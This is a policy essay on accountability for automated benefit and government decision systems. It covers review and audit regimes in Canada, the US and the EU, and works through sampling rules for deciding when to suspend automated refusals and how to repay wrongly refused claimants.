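Peer review has an expert check a system before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* applies to federal systems at impact Level II or above. Reviewers check the department's answers to the impact questionnaire, including whether it has claimed too low a level, and the department must publish the review or a summary before launch. However, the department chooses the reviewers. They also do not have to reproduce the system's results, so a wrong calculation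 could pass if the documents describe it well.

Requiring a named senior official to sign off makes it harder for her to say later that nobody told her about the risks. This works best if she has to read the objections first, because otherwise she may sign whatever her staff give her.

External auditors can compare the paperwork with what happened, but in Ontario they did so only after suppliers had been approved. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the purchase of software that writes up doctors' appointments. Of the 20 approved suppliers, 11 had submitted no outside audit report or security certificate, and five had left out risk and privacy assessments that the tender required. The ministry in charge of AI had also not decided who should track projects once they were approved.

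A regulator can act sooner if it can demand logs and run its own test claims. Courts usually act later, but a judgment can change what every agency must check. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached its equality duty by never checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, even though nobody had proved that it was. Legislators should likewise make failure to check for bias a breach in itself.

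Fines work poorly against public bodies. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the childcare benefits scandal, or less than €5 for each household receiving the benefit. The tax authority paid the fine with taxpayers' money, which went back to the treasury.

Losing the authority to operate the system is a much stronger threat, because the office would then have to find staff to do the work. A statute could let an office automate refusals for two years at a time, with renewal only if the office produces its error rates.

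### Canada's record

Canada's directive requires departments to publish an impact assessment before launching any automated decision system developed or bought since April 2020. In 2024, The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published assessments. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a list of more than 400 AI systems in 42 institutions.

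*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries. Departments were already using 39% of the systems, or about 160. Departments did not necessarily break the rule about 140 times, because the two counts are more than a year apart, some systems predate the rule, and 86% of the entries are internal tools, many of which make no decisions about the public.

Nobody outside government can work out the true compliance rate from the register, because it does not link systems to their assessments. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa asks for such links and suggests that only some of the assessments are public, though all are meant to be. Das and colleagues also found that entries rarely explain how departments train staff or how officials use their own judgement. More than 150 federal bodies do not appear in the register, they found,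 though some of those may have no AI to report.

The register is an early version for consultation. According to the Government of Canada, officials assembled it from existing sources, including impact assessments, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions.

To "increase and verify" compliance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official in each department confirm compliance to the Secretariat before a system launches, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. Departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to correct faults. These proposals suggest that, five years after the directive took effect, the Secretariat had no routine way of knowing which departments were complying. The review also proposed ending the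 duty to release source code, which would leave outsiders with less to check. The government reports that its June 2025 amendments strengthened senior accountability and monitoring.

### The American deadline

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a stricter rule, memorandum M-25-21. Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI used to decide benefits or detect benefit fraud is high-impact. Agencies must:

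- test the system before launch
- complete an impact assessment, which a colleague from outside the project reviews and an official signs to accept the risk
- monitor the system in use
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer timely human review and appeals, where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or safely stop using the AI. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt. Software that follows only human-written rules is also exempt, so the memorandum, like the EU's AI Act, would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging. The memorandum also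 gives the public no enforceable rights.

*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, an article on the government technology news site FedScoop, describes what 28 agencies did. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy relabelled some uses as not high-impact, which took those uses outside the rules. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

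Few agencies had used waivers, and an agency has little need of one if it can reclassify a system as not high-impact. FedScoop describes a waiver at the Department of Energy for a document search tool that the department did not even class as high-impact.

The inventories show how often this may be happening. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600. Researchers could match by name 207 uses that agencies had placed in the equivalent category in 2024. Agencies had downgraded 32 of them, usually because the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports another 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Some of these judgments may be right. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist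 who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is a principal basis for one. A statute should therefore classify uses by whether AI is part of the decision.

Brookings also found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. Agencies began publishing these inventories in January, before the deadline. When an entry is blank, the public cannot tell whether anyone ran the test.

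Auditors have found gaps that the inventories alone would not reveal. In an early audit, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, judged five agencies' inventories comprehensive and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. The Small Business Administration had used machine learning to look for loan fraud since at least 2021 but published no inventory until March 2026, although a 2022 law required one every year (FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*). That inventory listed no high-impact uses, and in September the agency's inspector general called for better classification (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)).

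The same month, the inspector general for tax found inconsistent records of data-quality checks on the tax service's high-impact models (FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026)). The service had also not yet assessed the risks of some uses, nearly six months after the deadline (Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026)).

### Enforcement in the European Union

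Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, suppliers must enter high-risk systems in an EU database. A public authority must also register its own use, and may not use a system that is missing from the database. Entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see.

National market surveillance authorities can demand documents and data, and can see the source code if other checks are not enough. They can order a supplier to correct a system or withdraw it, and anyone can complain to them. If the benefits office has reason to think that a high-risk system endangers people's rights, it must suspend the system and tell the supplier and the regulator. This duty is weak because an office that never rechecks its refusals may never find a reason to think so. A national law should therefore also require the office to recheck a sample of them.

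Most breaches carry fines of up to €15 million, or more for large companies, but each member state decides whether and how much its regulators can fine public bodies. A benefits office could therefore be fined millions in one country for a failure that would bring no fine in another.

The 2026 amendments mostly changed deadlines and the powers of the Commission's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone now supervises, and can inspect, systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company developed both. If the benefits office bought a drafting assistant from the developer of the underlying language model, the national regulator would not normally inspect it. Systems already in use by public authorities still have until August 2030 to comply.

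### Self-assessment or independent review

Self-assessment has advantages over outside review. Staff at a benefits office know which employers send wage data late and can stop a faulty rule the same afternoon, while an outside reviewer who visits every two years can do neither. Independent experts are also scarce, and a small council may not be able to afford one.

The argument for independent review is that people seldom look hard for faults they will be held responsible for. The American and Ontario audits support this, since outsiders found omissions that the agencies had left uncorrected. But "independent" can describe very different arrangements. The American reviewer of an impact assessment works inside the agency and may depend on its managers for promotion. Robodebt's outside reviewer, the Ombudsman, was independent and still approved the scheme, because officials controlled what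 he saw.

A reviewer's access to evidence therefore matters at least as much as who employs them. The benefits office can write its own assessment and monitor its software day to day, while an outside body draws the random samples, opens the original files and rechecks some of the results. Rechecking 50 refusals a month at 30 minutes each would take 300 hours a year.

### What to watch after launch

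The office needs some measures that give a quick warning and others that are slower but more reliable. The limits below are invented, on the assumption that the software refuses 15,000 of the 90,000 unflagged claims each year, or about 60 every working day.

| Measure | How often | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Number of refusals | Daily | More than 90: hold them until an official finds out why |
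| Age of employers' wage data | Daily | More than 30 days: send the affected claims to officials |
| Complaints and lost reviews with the same cause | Weekly | Three: search for similar decisions |
| Wrongful refusals in a random sample | Monthly | More than 4%: suspend automated refusals |
| Error rates for disabled tenants and other groups | Quarterly, with extra sampling | Twice the rate for other tenants: investigate, and suspend if a second sample agrees |
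| Errors that officials correct in planted claims | Yearly and after each change | Below 50%: reduce workloads and retest |

If staff discover that a rule misstates the law, they should switch it off at once, whatever the error rate.

### A rule for suspending refusals

Of the 15,000 automated refusals, 300 (2%) are wrong. Suppose a minister sets the limit at 4%, and the office must suspend automated refusals if the error rate in a monthly random sample exceeds it.

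The sample can mislead the office by chance in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the software is working normally, with 2% of refusals wrong, but more than 4% of the sampled refusals are wrong. A missed failure occurs when a fault has raised the true rate to 8% but the sample shows 4% or less. In a sample of 200 refusals, the office would normally expect four errors and would suspend the software at nine or more. The figures in this table come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of errors.

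| Refusals rechecked each month | Errors that trigger suspension | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed failure | Hours a year, at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 7.8% | 22.6% | 300 |
| 100 | 5 | 5.1% | 9.0% | 600 |
| 200 | 9 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1,200 |
| 400 | 17 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2,400 |

These chances are for a single month. Over a year, monthly samples of 50 would produce at least one false alarm 62% of the time, and monthly samples of 200 would do so 22% of the time.

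The office cannot rely on its existing random sample of 900 unflagged claims a year, because it would contain only about 12 refusals a month. With so few refusals, a single error puts the error rate above 4%. The office would suspend working software about one month in five and miss the failure more than a third of the time.

A sample of 200 seems reasonable. Checking it takes most of one official's year, but a fault that raises the error rate to 8% produces 100 wrongful refusals a month instead of 25. The office can also make false alarms less disruptive. When a sample exceeds the limit, the office suspends refusals and rechecks another 200 within a week. If that sample is within the limit and staff have found no fault, refusals resume. Working software would fail both samples less than once in 2,000 months, while software with an 8% error rate would fail the second sample 98% of the time.

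Smaller faults are harder to catch. At a true rate of 5%, a monthly sample of 200 stays within the limit about one month in three. The chance that it does so three months in a row is only about 3.5%.

All these figures hold only if the people rechecking refusals find every error. If they find only 60%, a true error rate of 8% will be measured as 4.8%, and the chance of missing the failure rises from about 2% to 37%. Careless rechecking would therefore do more damage than halving the sample, and an office that fears suspension has a motive to recheck carelessly. This is the best reason to have outsiders repeat some of the checks.

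### After the office switches refusals off

The software can keep making awards while officials decide every claim it would have refused. At 30 minutes each, 1,250 claims a month take 625 hours, the work of more than five full-time officials. The office has four reviewers, and they are already busy. It needs an agreement to borrow staff from other councils, and a legal power to make provisional payments if tenants would otherwise wait too long. Without a plan like this, managers will find reasons not to suspend the system. Canada's directive requires continuity plans at Levels III and IV in case a system is unavailable.

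The office must then reopen past decisions. Suppose staff trace the fault to a software update three months earlier. In that time the software refused 3,750 claims, and at an error rate of 8%, about 300 of those refusals were wrong. Staff can correct the program and rerun all 3,750 claims. Officials then examine every claim whose result changes, and a random selection of the rest in case the correction missed something.

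They can do this only if the office has kept the data the software used. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a fault that goes unnoticed for two years. The office should keep its records for as long as it can demand repayment from a tenant.

The law may also limit back payments. Under section 27 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998, when a court or the Upper Tribunal corrects officials' reading of the law in one person's appeal, other claimants generally cannot get arrears for the period before the ruling. A statute on automated decisions should remove such limits, and the deadlines for appeals, whenever the error was in the software. Governments defend the limits because they protect budgets from large unexpected bills, but it is odd for an office to keep money because nobody noticed its mistake sooner.

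Most affected tenants will not have appealed. Michigan's agency rechecked fraud penalties that nobody had appealed, and Australia repaid Robodebt recipients whether or not they had complained. The benefits office should likewise pay the arrears without waiting for tenants to submit a form. It should write to them explaining what went wrong, how staff worked out the sum, and how to claim for further losses such as bank charges.

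Some letters will go to homes the tenants have already lost. Officials should telephone those people first, look for newer addresses in other public records, and ask advice charities to help find the rest. Someone outside the project should then decide whether the software may refuse claims again, after seeing the repaired version pass a test on a new sample of cases.
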